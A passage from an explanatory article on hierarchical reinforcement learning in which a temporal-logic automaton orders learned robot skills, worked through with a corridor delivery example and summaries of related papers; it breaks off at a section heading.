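# Hierarchical control with a logic layer over learned skills

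## What does it mean to separate the task from its execution?

Hierarchical control with a logic layer over learned skills divides the controller of a robot or other agent into two parts. The upper part, the logic layer, is an automaton or a set of rules that tracks how much of a task the agent has done and determines which subgoals may come next. The lower part is a collection of skills, usually neural networks, each trained to reach one subgoal. The skills are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The logic comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking programs and circuits against exact specifications.

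In a small delivery task, a robot must fetch package c, then package a unless the customer cancels a, and it must never touch an obstacle. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this task to test a method that plans over trained skills with an automaton. The robot in that paper moves on a grid, but the example here uses a simpler floor plan. A corridor of eleven squares runs from west to east, with package a at the west end, package c at the east end and the robot in the middle. A twelfth square, a bay off the corridor, holds an obstacle.

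### Why the present state is not enough

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for the next state, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning aims to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

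The natural state for the delivery robot is the square it stands on. From the middle square, it should go east before it has c and west afterwards, but a policy whose only input is the square must treat both cases the same way. If the policy is to go east on every square before c, the robot reaches c and then shuttles between c and the square next to it. A policy that chooses east or west at random with equal probability, and turns round at the ends, eventually finishes, but takes 175 moves on average, compared with 15 by the direct route.

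The reward has the same problem. The robot should earn a reward for arriving at the west end only if it already has c, but a function of a single step (s, a, s′) must return the same value whether it has c or not. Such a reward is called non-Markovian.

The problem is in the state description, and an engineer could fix it by adding a flag for "has c". That works for one package, but in longer tasks it is easy to forget a flag or keep an unnecessary one, and the flags tend to get lost in the reward code. With a logic layer, the designer writes down the task and derives from that text what the controller has to remember.

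### Skills

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning usually call a skill an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that picks the actions while it runs, and β is a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A grasping skill for a robot arm might start whenever an object is nearby and stop once the gripper holds it. The delivery robot needs two skills, "reach c" and "reach a". Each may start on any square and stops on the square where its package lies.

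Skills reduce the number of decisions the controller makes. A higher-level function called the meta-policy picks a skill, which runs until it stops, and then the meta-policy picks again. Moving along the corridor takes two choices instead of fifteen. Because a skill can last for any number of steps, the process at this level is a semi-Markov decision process, in which transitions take a variable amount of time. Standard planning and learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees in such a process.

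Klissarov and colleagues also describe two drawbacks. A controller that can act only through its skills may be unable to produce the best behaviour. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors can fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. A controller that waits for each skill to stop also cannot change course while a skill is running. If the robot is halfway through "reach a" when the customer cancels a, it covers the remaining squares unnecessarily, unless the designer allows interruptions.

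An option does not record which packages the robot already has. When Araki and colleagues ran a controller with options and no automaton, it showed no ability to complete their tasks.

### Writing the task down

The designer first chooses propositions, which are statements about the world that are true or false at each moment. The delivery task needs four: c (the robot is at package c), a (it is at package a), o (it is touching an obstacle) and can (a cancellation of package a arrives). Araki and colleagues sort propositions by how much control the agent has over them. The agent should bring about subgoals such as c and a and avoid safety propositions such as o, but it does not control events such as can.

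The labelling function connects these symbols to the environment by mapping a state, or a step (s, a, s′), to the set of propositions that hold: {c} at the east end, {a} at the west end, {o} in the bay, and the empty set everywhere else. The cancellation does not depend on the floor plan, and Araki and colleagues give events their own labelling function. A run of the robot therefore produces a sequence of labels, and the task is a condition on such sequences.

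Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for conditions of this kind. It takes "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) from ordinary logic and adds operators for time:

- ○φ, "next": φ holds at the next moment.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later moment. This is short for "true U φ".
- □φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later moment. This is short for ¬◇¬φ.

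Nesting the operators gives order. The formula ◇(c ∧ ◇a) holds when the robot reaches c at some moment and reaches a then or later. An early visit to a does no harm; a designer who wanted to forbid one would add ¬a U c. The whole task, in the version of Araki and colleagues with one pair of brackets added so that the obstacle clause covers both cases, is

((◇(c ∧ ◇a) ∧ □¬can) ∨ (◇c ∧ ◇can)) ∧ □¬o

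Under this formula, the robot must reach c and then a if no cancellation ever comes, but only c if a cancellation comes at some point. In both cases, it must never touch an obstacle. Formulas like this are compact but easy to get wrong. A caption in the paper's appendix has ◇a in place of ◇c in the second case, which the robot could satisfy by fetching the cancelled package and leaving c behind.

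### From formula to automaton

A formula about the whole future is of little use to a controller that has to act now. The controller can instead track what remains to be done with a finite automaton, which is a graph with finitely many nodes, including one start node and at least one accepting node. At each moment, the automaton reads the current label and follows the matching arrow. A run succeeds if it reaches an accepting node. The current node is called the automaton state.

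One way to build the graph is to ask, after each label, which formula the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Leave the obstacle aside for a moment. The two cases then combine into ◇(c ∧ ◇a) ∨ (◇c ∧ ◇can), because a run that reaches c and then a passes whether or not a cancellation ever comes. Once c has come true, the remainder is ◇(a ∨ can). If the cancellation comes first, the remainder is ◇c. Each distinct remainder becomes a node, and one more node stands for "nothing remains". The obstacle adds a node with no way out, which makes five:

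- "start": the robot has fetched nothing. The label c leads to "c fetched", can leads to "only c needed", and both at once lead to "finished".
- "c fetched": either a or can leads to "finished".
- "only c needed": c leads to "finished".
- "finished": the accepting state, where the run ends.
- "violated": o leads here from every unfinished state, and no arrow leads out.

Any other label leaves the automaton where it is.

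In a run without a cancellation, the robot goes east from the middle. For the first four moves the labels are empty and the automaton stays in "start". The fifth move produces the label {c}, and the automaton goes to "c fetched". After ten moves west, the label is {a}, and the automaton goes to "finished". If the robot had gone to the west end first, the label {a} would have changed nothing, because "start" has no arrow for it.

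In another run the customer cancels early. The robot has gone two squares east when the label {can} arrives, and the automaton moves to "only c needed". Three moves later the label is {c}, and the task ends after five moves in total. If the cancellation had come later, when the robot was already on its way from c to a, the automaton would have moved to "finished" immediately, whatever square the robot was on.

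Software such as SPOT translates LTL into automata. A finite automaton is enough when a finite run can determine whether the formula holds. The syntactically co-safe fragment of LTL guarantees this by excluding "always" and allowing "not" only in front of single propositions. The combined formula for the two cases is in this fragment, but the longer version with □¬can is not.

Other tasks have no end. "Keep returning to the charging station" is written □◇h, where h means that the robot is at the station, and no finite stretch of behaviour proves that the robot will keep returning. A Büchi automaton has the same kind of graph but reads infinite sequences, and it accepts a run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton.

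The safety constraint □¬o also covers all time, so a finite run can violate it with a single touch of an obstacle but can't prove that it always holds. In a Büchi automaton for a pure safety constraint, every state is accepting, and a violation is a label with no arrow to follow. Because the delivery ends, the plain "violated" node is enough here. Araki and colleagues instead leave o out of the task automaton and penalize it in the reward, with 1,000 points for a touch and 1 point for a step. This strongly discourages touching an obstacle but doesn't make it impossible.

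### The product process

The product process combines the automaton and the environment into one process whose state is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the automaton's. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). The labelling function L labels that step, and the automaton moves from u to δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), where δ is its transition function. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, because a reward that depends on the history of environment states depends only on the current step when the state is the pair. A policy that takes the pair as input can therefore make the correct move in both (middle, "start"), where it is east, and (middle, "c fetched"), where it is west.

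The size of the product is the number of environment states times the number of automaton states, here 12 × 5 = 60. How fast it grows depends on what the controller must store to carry out the task. Fetching ten packages in a fixed order takes eleven automaton states, one for each count from zero to ten. Fetching them in any order takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the automaton must record which packages the robot already has. On twelve squares, that makes 12,288 pairs instead of 132.

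An agent can learn on the pairs as a single flat problem, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use as their baseline. The problem can be split because the automaton state doesn't affect how the robot moves, and the robot affects the automaton only through labels. "Reach c" can therefore be the same skill in "start" and in "only c needed", so the robot has to learn it only once, on twelve squares. A designer can also change the task without changing the skills.

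The split leads to worse behavior when the best way to reach one subgoal depends on the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that must bring coffee to an office. If its skill was trained only to get coffee quickly, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station, even if using another one would make the whole trip shorter.

### What the designer writes and what the agent learns

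The division of labour between designer and learning has moved back and forth since the 1990s. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) had the designer write a partial program and left the gaps to learning. Their hierarchies of abstract machines are finite-state programs with four kinds of state, which execute an action, call another machine, stop and return control to the caller, or choose among several continuations. Only the choices are learned. For example, the designer might specify that the robot carries an object to the door after picking it up, but leave open which object it picks. One of Parr and Russell's own examples is a grid of about 3,600 states, with a small controller for getting round obstacles that leaves some of its moves open. Such a program reduces the search, but learning can do no better than the best policy consistent with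 it, so training cannot correct steps that the designer put in the wrong order.

In the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published in 1999, the agent learns which option to run in which state instead of following such a program. The designer supplies the options, or the subgoals for training them. For the delivery robot, the designer would supply "reach c" and "reach a", and the agent would have to learn from the reward that c comes first.

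*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) does nearly the reverse. The designer supplies a policy sketch, which is an ordered list of skill names, such as "get wood" followed by a crafting step, but doesn't define the skills. Each name has its own neural network, and the networks run in the order of the list. Each network can choose an ordinary action or a STOP action, which passes control to the next network. The agent gets a reward only when it completes the whole task. The names acquire a meaning because different tasks use the same ones. For example, "get wood" appears in the sketches for making planks and making sticks, so one network has to serve both. Training begins with short sketches because an agent that acts at random almost never reaches the reward on tasks of four or five steps.

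Andreas and colleagues tried this in a crafting game, in a maze with keys and doors, and with a simulated four-legged robot on a winding cliff path, and it did better than methods that had to discover the skills unaided. A sketch requires very little from the designer, who needs neither propositions nor a labelling function. But it is only a list, such as "fetch c, fetch a", so it cannot express a condition such as "unless the customer cancels".

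Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and three co-authors introduced in 2018, can include branches and loops. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. The function δᵤ maps a state and a label to the next state, and δᵣ assigns each state the reward function that applies while the machine is in that state. In the simple version, δᵣ instead returns a number for each state and label.

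The coffee errand needs only two states besides the terminal ones. The machine stays in u₀ until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to u₁, and outputs a reward of 1 when the agent arrives at the office. If the agent steps on one of the building's decorations on the way, the episode ends with no reward. Putting a reward of 1 on every arrow into "finished" and 0 on every other arrow turns the delivery automaton into a reward machine. A designer could also put a smaller reward on the arrow from "start" to "c fetched", which a formula that is only true or false cannot express. A task without an end has no terminal states, so F is empty. A reward machine has finite memory. It can distinguish two histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it cannot keep an unbounded count of how often the robot has visited a square.

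With a reward machine, the designer writes the propositions, the labelling function and the machine, and the agent learns all of the movement. Toro Icarte and colleagues defend this division by pointing out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so the programmer may as well let the agent use its structure. This is a good argument for the machine, but it is weaker for the labelling function because that can be much harder to write. In a grid world it is a lookup from squares to symbols, while on a physical robot somebody has to build a detector for "at package c" and another for "touching an obstacle".

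## How does the logic layer choose and order skills?

An automaton shows which labels would move a task forward, but often more than one would. If the task requires package a or package b, either skill makes progress, and the automaton contains no distances for comparing them. The meta-policy therefore has to take into account both what the task still requires and how far the robot would have to travel from its current position to complete each skill.

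The Logical Options Framework of Araki and colleagues chooses and orders skills by planning. It first trains one skill for each subgoal, then computes a meta-policy from the automaton and the skills' costs. This computation needs no new experience in the environment.

### Splitting the formula

The designer writes the specification as two formulas joined by "and". The task formula, which verification researchers call a liveness property, covers what must happen and becomes the automaton. The safety formula covers what must never happen and becomes a set of costs. In the delivery task, □¬o is the safety formula and everything before it is the task formula.

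Subgoals such as *a* and *c* appear only in the task formula, and each must hold in exactly one state of the environment. Safety propositions such as *o* appear only in the safety formula and may hold in many states. Events such as *can* may appear in the task formula, but the robot must be able to reach the accepting state from every automaton state through subgoals alone. "Fetch *c*, then wait for the customer to ring" breaks this rule because the robot cannot make the customer ring.

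A formula is harder to divide when a subgoal also occurs in a safety rule. The designer can then add a "safety twin", a second proposition that holds in the same state as the subgoal and replaces it in the safety rule.

### One skill per subgoal

As in the corridor example, a skill may start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal. Because of the penalties for steps and obstacles, the robot learns a short route that keeps clear of obstacles. This training does not use the automaton.

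For planning, Araki and colleagues reduce each skill to two functions. For a skill g, named after its subgoal, R_g(s) is the expected total reward from starting g in state s and running it until it stops. T_g(s′|s) is the probability that it stops in s′, discounted by the time it takes. If the skill always reaches its subgoal and there is no discounting, as in the experiments, T_g is 1 for the subgoal's state and 0 for every other state. Computing R_g takes almost no extra work, because common training methods estimate it anyway. R_g reduces a trip of a hundred steps to a single number, which the planner needs only for states where a skill can start, typically the initial position and the subgoals.

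### Logical value iteration

Value iteration is a standard planning method. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly improves the values by looking one decision ahead. Here the states are pairs of an automaton state u and an environment state s, and each decision is a choice of skill. Sweep k of the computation updates every pair as follows:

Q_k(u, s, g) = R_F(u) · R_g(s) + Σ_u′ Σ_e Σ_s′ T_F(u′ | u, L(s′), e) · P(e) · T_g(s′ | s) · V_k₋₁(u′, s′)

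V_k(u, s) = max over g of Q_k(u, s, g)

The first term is the reward for running skill g now. R_F(u) is a weight the designer can give each automaton state, and Araki and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. The sums give the average value of the situation after the skill stops in s′, events e occur (with probability P(e)), and the automaton reads the labels and moves to u′. T_F is the automaton's transition function, written as a probability that is always 0 or 1. Once the values settle, the meta-policy picks the skill with the highest Q for the current pair.

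### Fetching a or b, then c

One of the test tasks is "a or b, then c", written ◇((a ∨ b) ∧ ◇c). Its automaton needs three states: "start", "only c left" and "finished". Suppose package a is at the west end of a corridor and the robot starts two squares east of it. Package b is four squares east of the robot, and package c is three squares east of b. The robot loses 1 point per move.

Among the skills that move the automaton forward, a greedy robot picks the one with the smallest immediate penalty. It goes west to a for 2 points, then turns round and walks the whole corridor to c for another 9, a total of 11. Going east to b for 4 points and then on to c for 3 would have totaled 7.

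To keep the sums short, consider only skills that move the automaton forward. All values begin at zero, so in the first sweep "reach a" scores −2 and "reach b" scores −4, and the planner prefers a, just as the greedy robot does. The same sweep also finds that finishing the task costs 9 from a and 3 from b. The second sweep adds these costs in:

| Automaton state | Robot's position | Skill | Reward for the skill | Value afterwards | Q |
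|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only c left | at a | reach c | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| only c left | at b | reach c | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| start | initial square | reach a | −2 | −9 | −11 |
| start | initial square | reach b | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The planner now chooses b. It takes longer to reach this choice if it considers every skill in every position, because it must also determine that repeating "reach a" at a gains nothing. If each such repeat counts as one move, "reach b" becomes the top choice in the seventh sweep.

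The formula checks labels only where a skill stops. A robot that began with "reach c" would pass b on the way and finish in the same seven moves, but the planner gives that choice −13 because it assumes that the robot arrives at c with the automaton still in "start" and has to go back for b. This doesn't make the route longer here, because "reach b" followed by "reach c" covers the same squares.

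### When the plan is optimal

Araki and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the plan completes the task and has the same expected return as the best policy that could choose every single move on the product process. The conditions are:

- Each subgoal holds in exactly one state, and the robot can reach every state from every other.
- The optimal skill for a subgoal always reaches it. This is true if every step has a negative but finite reward and a run ends only at the subgoal, because never arriving then costs an infinite amount.
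- The optimal meta-policy always reaches the accepting state. This follows in the same way if the weights R_F are positive and the run ends only there.
- The robot can reach the accepting state from every other automaton state through subgoals alone.
- The robot knows from the start of a run which events will occur.

The single-state condition rules out the coffee problem from the previous section, where the nearest station was not the best one for what came next. If there is only one station, the skill always stops in the same place, so the best way to get there does not depend on what comes next.

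Wandering forever incurs an infinite penalty only without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 point per step, the total is 100 points. If reaching the package would incur a larger penalty than that, the skill would score better by never arriving.

A cancellation is much less of a surprise when the robot knows the events in advance. Araki and colleagues say that the robot still completes the task if it learns of events only as they happen, but the proof of optimality no longer applies. The proof also assumes that each skill is optimal, and a trained neural network only approximates an optimal skill.

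### What this guarantees for safety

The theorem guarantees that the task formula is satisfied, but not the safety formula. The penalty for touching an obstacle is finite and the penalty for failing to finish is infinite, so if the only way to a package leads through an obstacle, the optimal skill goes through it. Araki and colleagues state this in their appendix. Even where there is a way around, with a penalty of 1,000 points, going through the obstacle is better if the detour is more than 1,000 moves longer.

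They suggest that a designer who puts safety first could end the run at any violation, giving up the guarantee that the robot finishes the task. Ending the run is probably not enough by itself. If the robot loses a point at every step, ending the run stops the losses, so a robot with no safe route would still score higher by touching the obstacle than by wandering forever. The designer would also have to penalise a violation more than any behaviour that avoids it.

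Safety rules are also harder to change than tasks. A new task needs only a new plan, but a new obstacle changes the routes the skills follow, so the robot has to relearn the skills. Because each skill is trained without the task automaton, the basic method can't express a rule that depends on progress through the task, such as "stay out of the bay while carrying c". The appendix describes a workaround in which the skills also receive the state of a separate safety automaton.

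### How it performed

Araki and colleagues tested the framework in three simulated domains. The delivery domain is a grid with three packages, a home base and obstacles. In the reacher domain, a two-link arm has to touch coloured balls, and in the pick-and-place domain, a robot arm packs food items into a lunchbox. Only the delivery domain has obstacles, so it is the only one that tests safety, and there they measured total reward rather than counting violations.

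Each domain had four tasks. In the terms of the delivery domain, they were:

- a, then b, then c, then home.
- c, then a unless the customer cancels a.
- a or b, then c.
- a or b, then c unless the customer cancels c, then home.

The experiments compared the main method with four alternatives: a version that learns the meta-policy by Q-learning, a greedy chooser, options without an automaton, and a reward machine. Q-learning estimates the value of each choice from sampled runs, so it does not need the automaton's transition function beforehand. It reached the same returns as value iteration. The greedy chooser trained just as quickly but reached lower returns on the two tasks that contain an "or". The gap was clear in the grid and small with the arms. The options without an automaton failed, as described in the previous section.

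Araki and colleagues kept the trained skills and changed the task. Value iteration then found a new meta-policy in 10 to 50 retraining steps, Q-learning took about 50 to 250, and the greedy chooser needed none. Training the skills had taken tens of thousands of steps, so reusing them saves far more steps than the choice of planner does.

The reward machine learned much more slowly. Its agent trained one policy for each automaton state and received a reward only at the end of the task, while the skills received one at every subgoal. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that the reward machine would probably have learned about as fast with a reward for each step through the automaton. The result therefore supports frequent rewards more than separate skills.

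In the reacher domain, however, the reward machine ended with the higher return. A moving arm almost never hits an exact point, so the subgoals are small spheres, which breaks the single-state condition. Where in the sphere the arm arrives, and at what speed, affects how quickly it can reach the next one. Training a skill to reach one sphere doesn't account for this, but a policy trained on the whole task can swing through one sphere towards the next. According to the main text, the reward machine has the same advantage in both arm domains, but the appendix supports this only for the reacher. In the pick-and-place domain, the reward machine had not found a solution after 10 million training steps.

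The reacher result took about 800,000 training steps, compared with 45,000 for the skills. It is also based on little data, with one trained policy per task and ten test runs. The pick-and-place results are based on two test runs.

### Rewarding progress through the automaton

Skills can also be extracted from a single policy trained on the whole task. In *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) train such a policy on pairs of environment state and automaton state. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the automaton leaves its current state, and discounting makes early rewards worth more. After training, they obtain a skill by holding the automaton state fixed in the policy's input. In an 8 × 10 grid where the agent had to visit a and b in either order, the policy for each automaton state led the agent to whatever it still had to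 visit. The automaton acts as the meta-policy, because its current state determines which skill runs.

With this reward, the choice between a and b depends on the discount factor. In the corridor, the route through a earns γ² + γ¹¹ and the route through b earns γ⁴ + γ⁷. For γ = 0.95, the value in Li and colleagues' grid, these come to 1.47 and 1.51, so the agent goes to b. For γ = 0.8, they come to 0.73 and 0.62, so it goes to a. Araki and colleagues also point out that an agent rewarded for every transition may learn to prefer a route through the automaton with twenty transitions over a route with only one, because it collects more rewards on the long route, even if the short one takes less effort.

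Li and colleagues' main interest is in combining tasks. Suppose that an agent has learned two tasks and must now do both. The new automaton is a product of the two old ones, and its state records the progress in each. The agent's Q-function, which gives the expected future reward for each action in each state, splits in the same way:

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ − Q₁∧₂

Q₁ and Q₂ count rewards for progress in each task. The last term subtracts the reward counted twice when a single step advances both. Li and colleagues start with the sum of the two learned functions, estimate the last term from experience stored during the earlier training, and refine the result on the same experience. These steps require no new interaction with the environment. In the grid, the sum alone was optimal because no square belonged to both tasks.

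The method was also tested in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, with 17 objects to pick up and 39 places to put them. One task was to put an apple in the fridge, and the other was to put any object the user named in any place the user named. The automaton for both tasks together had 23 states and 110 transitions. The combined policy did considerably better than a policy trained from scratch on both tasks together. Each "go to" was a single ready-made action, so the experiment tested the order of actions but not movement.

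The agent failed to learn the apple task from the least detailed formula. Its success rose as Li and colleagues wrote more of the intermediate steps into the formula, which meant they were supplying part of the solution along with the task.

### Searching a graph of unreliable skills

Araki and colleagues assume that a skill always reaches its subgoal. If skills sometimes fail, the order chosen under this assumption may not be the best. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, choose the order most likely to succeed. The designer specifies the task in a small language with four constructions: achieve a condition, do one task after another, do one task or another, and do a task while ensuring that a condition always holds. Their method, DiRL, turns this specification into a graph in which each node is a region to reach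 and each edge is a skill for getting from one region to the next.

An edge whose skill succeeds with probability P has a weight of −log P. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can therefore find it. A trip that violates the safety condition counts as a failure, so DiRL can't improve a plan's score by taking a shorter route through an obstacle. It can still return a plan that often hits an obstacle if it finds no better one.

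For "a or b, then c", suppose that the robot reaches a with probability 0.95 but gets from a to c only half the time, and that its chances are 0.8 for reaching b and 0.9 for going on to c. The search proceeds as follows:

1. DiRL trains both skills that leave the start. Their costs are 0.05 for a and 0.22 for b.
2. Region a is nearer, so DiRL trains the skill from a to c. The path through a now costs 0.74 in total.
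3. Region b, at 0.22, is the nearest one left, so DiRL trains the skill from b to c. The path through b costs 0.33.
4. The nearest region left is c, by way of b, and the search ends. The plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, against 0.475 through a.

If the skill from a to c had succeeded nine times out of ten, the path through a would have had a total weight of only 0.16. The search would have ended before it reached b, and DiRL would never have trained the skill from b to c. Waiting until the search needs a skill saves training and also determines where that skill has to start. DiRL trains the skill from a to c from the positions where the robot actually ends up after the skill for a, whereas the Logical Options Framework has a single "reach c" skill for all starting points.

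The search is also inexact, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge costs are fixed, but here an edge's cost depends on where the previous skills left the robot. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore call the search order a heuristic. They prove a lower bound on the success of the path that DiRL returns, but they don't prove that it is the best path.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a simulated building of sixteen rooms, on five tasks made of one to five sections. Each section required reaching one of two rooms and then a third while avoiding an obstacle. DiRL learned all five tasks, and the number of training steps grew roughly in line with the number of edges in the graph. None of the competing methods, which included two based on reward machines, scaled beyond the second task. DiRL also learned three tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to grip, lift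 and place a block, and the competing methods again did poorly. The researchers attribute the gap to planning, because the reward-machine methods learn the order of the subtasks by trial and error even though the specification already contains the graph.

DiRL needs a simulator that can restart from any state the robot has visited before. Without one, the robot has to run its earlier skills each time to reach the place where it will practise. The finished plan is a fixed path, so the robot can't take one route from the left side of a region and another from the right. The language also has no conditions, so a designer can't write "unless the customer cancels".

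### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

The methods so far run one skill at a time, which can fail when a new task restricts how the robot may move. Suppose a robot has separate skills for reaching a button and a cylinder, and the new task is to go to the button and then the cylinder without entering a blue region. If a blue region lies on the shortest route, both skills lead through it, and changing their order doesn't help. Training a skill in advance for every Boolean condition isn't practical either, because three propositions already allow 2⁸ = 256 of them.

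*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the missing skill from the existing ones. The agent learns one base skill for each proposition. Each skill is a value function that also takes the intended goal as an input and penalises ending anywhere else. The agent combines these functions with simple arithmetic. For "A or B", it takes the larger of the two values, and for "A and B" the smaller. For "not A", it subtracts A's value from the sum of the highest and lowest values possible for that goal. To handle "never on the way", the agent's state also records whether it has entered a blue region since the run began.

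A skill machine is an automaton with one such combination for each state. To build it, Nangue Tasse and colleagues run value iteration on the reward machine, without the environment. In each state, the transition with the highest value determines what the agent should bring about, and the transitions with zero value, after which it can no longer succeed, determine what it must avoid. They then build the combined skill from the base skills without further training.

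Because this planning ignores the environment, it also ignores distances. In the corridor, the agent would combine "reach a" and "reach b" with "or" and go to whichever is nearer, so it would fetch a, for a total of 11. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that, in general, each step is optimal for its own part of the task, but the whole may not be. They prove that the agent completes the task and keeps to its constraints, provided that the environment is deterministic, the base skills are optimal, and the agent can bring about every transition's condition from any state. When the result is too slow, ordinary Q-learning can improve it, with the skill machine guiding the early exploration.

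In a grid-world office, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained eleven base skills for 100,000 steps and used them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee for as long as people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms in order, all without breaking any decorations. The skill machines came close to the best possible returns with no training on the tasks. With added Q-learning, they did better than all competing methods, which had 400,000 steps for each experiment.

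In a second test, the agent had to collect coloured shapes, working from images. The zero-shot policies were again close to optimal on average, but the agent sometimes failed on the two tasks with the strictest conditions, such as "blue objects or squares, but never blue squares", because small errors in the base skills added up. The proof does not cover this case, since the networks only approximate the optimal values. For continuous movement, the paper gives example trajectories but no success rates.

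### Planning without a labelling function

All of these planners need a hand-written labelling function. *Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization* (He, Liu and Ji, 2024) removes this need by using the skills themselves as detectors. If a skill earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the optimal skill's value function equals the probability of reaching the goal from the current state. A value close to 1 for "reach red" therefore suggests that the robot is at or near the red region.

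With four skills, a list of four such values describes the robot's situation. He and colleagues train a small network to predict how the list changes when a given skill runs for 100 steps. They write the tasks in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that works with real-valued signals and time limits. This logic gives each run a score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. They use the network's predictions to search for the sequence of skills with the highest score, and repeat the search from the robot's new position after every two skills.

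They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with a distance sensor and four coloured kinds of region, using skills from earlier work and 100 random formulas for each of three kinds of task. The robot succeeded on at least three quarters of the formulas of each kind, judged by the skills' own values. This also held when success was judged by actual distances for two kinds of task: reaching one region while avoiding another, and reaching a region and staying there. The results were worse for reaching several regions in sequence within a time limit. The controller sometimes switched to the next skill before the robot had reached the current region, and the trained skills did not always get the robot to the right position even when their values indicated success.

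## How does a policy network take in the automaton's state?

A policy in the product process needs two inputs, the environment's state and the automaton state. The environment's state is usually already a list of numbers, such as a position or a set of sensor readings. The automaton state is a node in a graph, so the designer has to decide how to represent it as numbers for the neural network. This decision largely determines whether the trained policy can carry out only one task or also tasks it has never seen.

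A variant of the delivery task shows how the designs differ. The robot starts in the middle of the same corridor and must fetch both packages, in either order, without touching the obstacle before it has both:

(¬o U a) ∧ (¬o U c)

The automaton has five states: "start", "a fetched", "c fetched", "finished" and "violated". The label {c} leads from "start" to "c fetched" and from "a fetched" to "finished". The label {a} leads from "start" to "a fetched" and from "c fetched" to "finished". The label {o} leads from every unfinished state to "violated".

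### A separate network for each automaton state

The simplest design has one policy or value function for each unfinished automaton state, so three here. Each takes only the robot's square as input, and the controller switches between them when the automaton changes state.

If the robot trained the three separately, it would have to explore the same corridor three times. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with Q-learning for reward machines. The automaton state doesn't affect how the robot moves, so a step that the robot takes in one automaton state is valid experience for all the others. After each step, the agent works out for every automaton state u which state u′ the label would have led to, and which reward r_u the machine would have output. It then updates every value function:

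Q_u(s, m) ← Q_u(s, m) + α [r_u + γ · max over m′ of Q_u′(s′, m′) − Q_u(s, m)]

Here m is the move the robot made, s′ is the square it reached, and α sets the size of the correction. If u′ is a terminal state, the term with γ is zero.

Suppose that finishing the task earns a reward of 1 and that the robot, which has fetched nothing yet, steps onto c's square. The label is {c}, and this single step gives three updates:

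- For "start", the automaton would move to "c fetched", with no reward.
- For "a fetched", it would move to "finished", with a reward of 1.
- For "c fetched", it would stay where it is, with no reward.

The robot has therefore learned how to finish from "a fetched" before ever reaching that state. If the value functions are tables instead of networks, the method converges to an optimal policy.

The value functions don't have to learn what the task is, because the automaton selects the right one. But the number of value functions grows with the size of the automaton. Fetching ten packages in any order would take more than a thousand, and each step would update all of them. They also work only for the automaton they were trained on. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that even a small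 change to the task, such as a different list of items for a warehouse robot to collect, requires retraining.

### The automaton state as a one-hot vector

A one-hot vector is a list of 0s with a single 1, whose position identifies an item. With five automaton states, "start" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "c fetched" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The designer appends this vector to the robot's observation and trains one network on the combined input. If the robot's square is also encoded as a one-hot vector, the input has 12 + 5 = 17 numbers, enough to distinguish all sixty pairs of square and automaton state in the product process. The cooking robots in the next section also use a policy that receives the automaton state.

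A single network can apply what it learns in one automaton state, such as how to stay out of the bay, to the others. But it has to learn from rewards what each position in the one-hot vector means. The agent can reuse each step of experience for every automaton state by storing copies with different one-hot vectors and the matching rewards.

This design doesn't carry over to new tasks either. In another automaton, the third position might stand for "only b left", and an automaton with six states would not fit into the vector. Abate and colleagues trace the problem to the usual translation programs, which number the automaton states arbitrarily. A policy for many tasks needs a fixed-size description of what remains to be done. The description should take little computation to update during a run and be similar for tasks that require similar behaviour.

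### The formula that remains

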